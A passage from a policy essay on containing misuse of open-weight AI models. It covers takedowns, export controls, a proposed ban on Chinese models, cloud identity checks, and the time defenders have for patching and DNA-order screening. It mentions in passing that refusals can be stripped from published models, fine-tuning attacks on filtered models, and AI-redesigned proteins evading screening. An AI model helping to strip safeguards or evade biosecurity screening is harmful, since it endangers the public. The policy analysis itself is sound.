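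Two days after Düzgün published this, Hugging Face had disabled all five. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found an exact copy of one file still available from Ollama, another popular source of models. Platforms could catch exact copies by sharing lists of file fingerprints. This wouldn't stop a determined uploader, because changing a single weight gives the file a new fingerprint.

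Users also move banned models to other sites. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models that imitate real people, under pressure from payment companies. Two months later the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face. The ban still made the models harder to find for anyone who didn't know where to look.

Removal therefore works best against ordinary users, who can't alter a model themselves. It does little against a skilled developer, who can strip the refusals from an official copy. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward makes this distinction to Stokel-Walker, but still thinks offering altered models to everyone creates its own risk. Platforms have more control over models that they also run for their users.

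### Export controls

Export controls require companies to get a licence before they send sensitive goods or technology abroad, but American rules mostly exempt published information. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to its control list. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the rule exempts weights that a developer has "published". The practical reason is that nobody can contain published weights, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. The department isn't enforcing the rule even for unpublished weights.

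On 12 June 2026 the department instead restricted two models that nobody could download. It told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it turned both models off for everybody. The department said it was worried about a possible jailbreak of the models' safeguards against hacking.

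The next day Z.AI released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised that any company could run the model on its own computers in any country. The timing was very convenient for Z.AI, because foreign customers had just seen Washington cut off an American product overnight. Lawfare presents the release as the market's reply to the directive, though it can't literally have been one, because Z.AI must have trained the model and planned its release well before 12 June.

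The directive's legal basis was also doubtful. Anthropic's weights stayed on its own servers, and foreign customers received only answers. One theory is that access counts as an export because a customer could use the answers to distil the model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog argues that distillation should be treated like the reverse engineering of software. Selling a finished program abroad doesn't count as exporting its source code, even though a patient engineer could reconstruct some of it. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reports that a customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

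The department lifted the restriction on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. Also in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). So the US government can get a closed American model withdrawn within hours, or keep it from most customers just by asking, but it can do neither with GLM-5.2.

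Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights, but "only at the right chokepoints". Chips are an obvious candidate because a company needs thousands of them to train a leading model, and they are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Controls on chips can't affect a model that is already public, but they might delay the next one.

The evidence on chip export controls is mixed. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) concludes that the controls do limit Chinese companies' computing power, but that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive models by using its chips more efficiently. Smuggling also weakens the controls, if the White House is right that Moonshot used banned chips in Thailand. The controls also don't stop people in China from running models that others have trained. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate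 over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 can run on chips made by Alibaba and Huawei.

The government could also require developers to get a licence before publishing weights. That might conflict with the American constitution's protection of free speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and advises legislators to build in protections for speech either way. The requirement also wouldn't stop developers in China from publishing weights there.

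### The proposed ban on Chinese models

American officials have looked for other ways to deal with Chinese weights since 2025. One was to use the Commerce Department's Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. Another was to issue an executive order that would make American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* reports that advisers who wanted lighter regulation blocked the early attempts.

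By June 2026 a panel of several government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). A month later Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the government might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, and anyone, including people in the United States, could then copy and modify them.

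No ban followed. The White House's August framework for reviewing new models stated that it did not restrict open models after their release, and officials were still negotiating separately over Chinese models (Axios, *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). By mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distilling American models, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026). Zhou describes narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases and technical defences against distillation.

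In November, Trump administration officials were considering whether to make US companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (Reuters, 2026) gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. The story describes the plan as a way to discourage use of Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support.

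An outright ban on Chinese AI models would be very hard to enforce. The Entity List was designed to control what Americans send to a company, not what they take from it. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* calls export controls on imports a "puzzling idea". A law could ban the use of the models directly, but officials would have to find out who was using them. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, identifies the downloadable weights as the main obstacle because people can run them on private machines.

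Altered copies make this even harder. Two days after the directive to Anthropic, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen. Anyone writing a ban would have to decide whether that model is Chinese, and whether it would still be Chinese after an American company trained it further.

A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use is hard to track. It compares the models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying for years after Congress warned against it in 2012, and which Congress later had to pay billions of dollars to remove. The comparison is useful for understanding how cheap technology spreads, but not for enforcement, because anyone can rename a model file, which makes it harder for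 an inspector to find than a Huawei antenna on a mast.

A ban could still change what large companies do, because they have lawyers, auditors and public products. That might be enough if Congress mainly fears dependence on China or hidden flaws in the models. A ban would do much less to prevent misuse. A criminal gang abroad could still use GLM-5.3 to attack an American hospital, while the hospital's security staff could no longer legally use it to defend against the attack.

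### Rented computers

Cloud companies could check who rents their chips, much as banks check who opens an account. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department hadn't finalized the rule when President Biden left office a year later.

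Such checks suit the training of leading models, because a provider can hardly miss a customer renting thousands of chips, and few criminals could pose as a customer of that size. The checks might also catch someone trying to run thousands of copies of an agent at once.

Compute reporting thresholds are much less useful against a person who alters or runs a published model. The 2023 executive order behind the proposal initially set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The longest attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models took about 1.3 × 10^19 operations by the European Commission's formula, roughly an eight-millionth of that. A threshold low enough to cover such an attack would also cover almost everyone who fine-tunes a model for ordinary reasons.

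Running a model is just as hard to trace. The most compressed version of GLM-5.3 in Cornelißen's list fits on three chips, and a customer who rents three chips looks like any small company. The provider might know the customer's name, but it wouldn't know what the model is doing unless it inspected the customer's data. A record of names would help the police after a crime, unless the criminal had used a stolen identity or a provider in a country that doesn't require such records.

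These checks do not affect small models. The image generators behind the best-documented harm run on a home computer, so their users do not need to rent computing power.

### The adaptation buffer

These controls all try to keep models away from people who would misuse them. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, doubts that this can work for long. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she points out that the first model with a new ability is very expensive to build, but the cost of matching it falls quickly. As that cost fell, keeping the ability from spreading would take more and more intrusive surveillance. She suggests that society treat the first model as a warning and prepare during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time before the ability becomes widely available.

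Defenders have roughly as long to prepare as open models take to catch up with closed ones. In July 2026, UK AISI put this lag at 4 to 7 months for hacking, and nobody has measured it well for biology. Defenders can have more time than the measured lag if a developer warns them before selling access to the model, and less if they take weeks to notice what the model can do. They also get no notice of when that time will run out. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was only about two months behind the best closed models in general ability when its weights were released, so a defence scheduled to be ready in six months may come too late.

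Here is how long some defences have taken:

| Defence | Time |
|---|---|
| Organisations fix half of the critical flaws that attackers are known to exploit | 55 days after the patch |
| They fix about 92% of them | One year after the patch |
| Regulators authorise a fully tested Covid-19 vaccine | 326 days after scientists publish the virus's genome |
| US rules on DNA screening take effect for federally funded buyers, as planned in 2024 | About one year after officials publish them |

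### Faster software patches

Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took 55 days to fix half of the flaws that attackers were already exploiting, and that 8% were still open after a year. If they had kept fixing half of the remaining flaws every 55 days, only about 1% would have been open by then. Some organisations are evidently far slower than the rest, and attackers can use a downloaded model to look for them. Security staff treat flaws that are already being exploited as urgent, so ordinary flaws probably stay open longer.

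Software makers also need time. If a maker takes the customary 90 days to fix a flaw and half of its customers install the fix within another 55 days, the other half are still exposed after almost five months. That uses up most of a buffer of 4 to 7 months, even if somebody found the flaw on the first day.

AI can shorten some of these steps. The models that find flaws can also suggest repairs, and automatic updates remove the wait for an administrator. Browser makers already update most users this way. Automatic updates are much harder for factories and hospitals, where staff want to test each update first because a faulty one might stop a machine that people depend on. Lee showed that GLM-5.3 can work out how to attack Firefox from the published fix, so faster installation now matters more.

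Patching also never ends. Defenders can use the buffer to fix old flaws, but programmers keep writing code with new ones. Once the weights are public, attackers and defenders can search that code with the same model, so defenders keep an advantage only if they check the code before they ship it.

### Screening DNA orders

In biology, the most promising control is on materials. A person with good instructions for making a virus still needs its genetic material, and laboratories usually order DNA from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with the genomes of dangerous viruses and bacteria and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering. This screening works regardless of which AI model the customer used, if any.

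The existing screening of DNA orders has large gaps. Members of the main industry group screen voluntarily and say they account for about 80% of the world's DNA synthesis capacity, so a buyer can look for a company outside the group. In a 2023 test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and 36 shipped them. The fragments were harmless by themselves and the FBI had approved the test, but it showed that a screening policy doesn't guarantee effective screening.

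AI also makes screening harder, because it can redesign a dangerous protein so that its DNA no longer resembles anything in the database. A team led by Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that screening software missed many such designs. The team warned the software's makers before publishing, and the improved versions caught about 97% of the designs that seemed most likely to work. This was a small example of the adaptation buffer, and it was possible because a handful of companies could update a few programs.

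Governments have been slower than the companies. In 2024, the United States published rules that would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025, days after the rules were due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a new version. That delay alone was almost as long as the shortest estimate of the lag in hacking. The rules also would not have covered private buyers without federal research grants.

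### Is a few months long enough?

A few months can be long enough when defenders know what to fix and a few companies can deliver the fix to everyone, as is the case with browser flaws but not with hospital machines.

The lag is clearly too short to prepare for an engineered virus. The Covid-19 vaccines were developed extraordinarily fast, but they still took longer than any recent estimate of the lag, and billions of people had yet to be vaccinated when they were authorised. Nobody can start on a vaccine during the lag anyway without knowing which virus to expect. Governments could prepare more general defences, such as stocks of good masks and systems to detect unfamiliar viruses in sewage, but these take years to pay for and build.

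For sexual images, the buffer ended in 2022. Most defences against them act after the harm. Since May 2026, for instance, the US Take It Down Act has required websites to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a request from the person shown. This limits how far an image spreads, but it doesn't stop anyone from making one, and it doesn't reach private forums.

Slowing the next open model would give defenders more time. Just Security accepts that export controls may gain some time, but doubts they can contain a technology that developers worldwide share and adapt. The delay helps only if somebody uses it, and the slowest defences have to start before any model reaches the dangerous level. A government that waits for the first alarming test result in biology would probably still be drafting its screening rules when an open-weight model reached the same capability.
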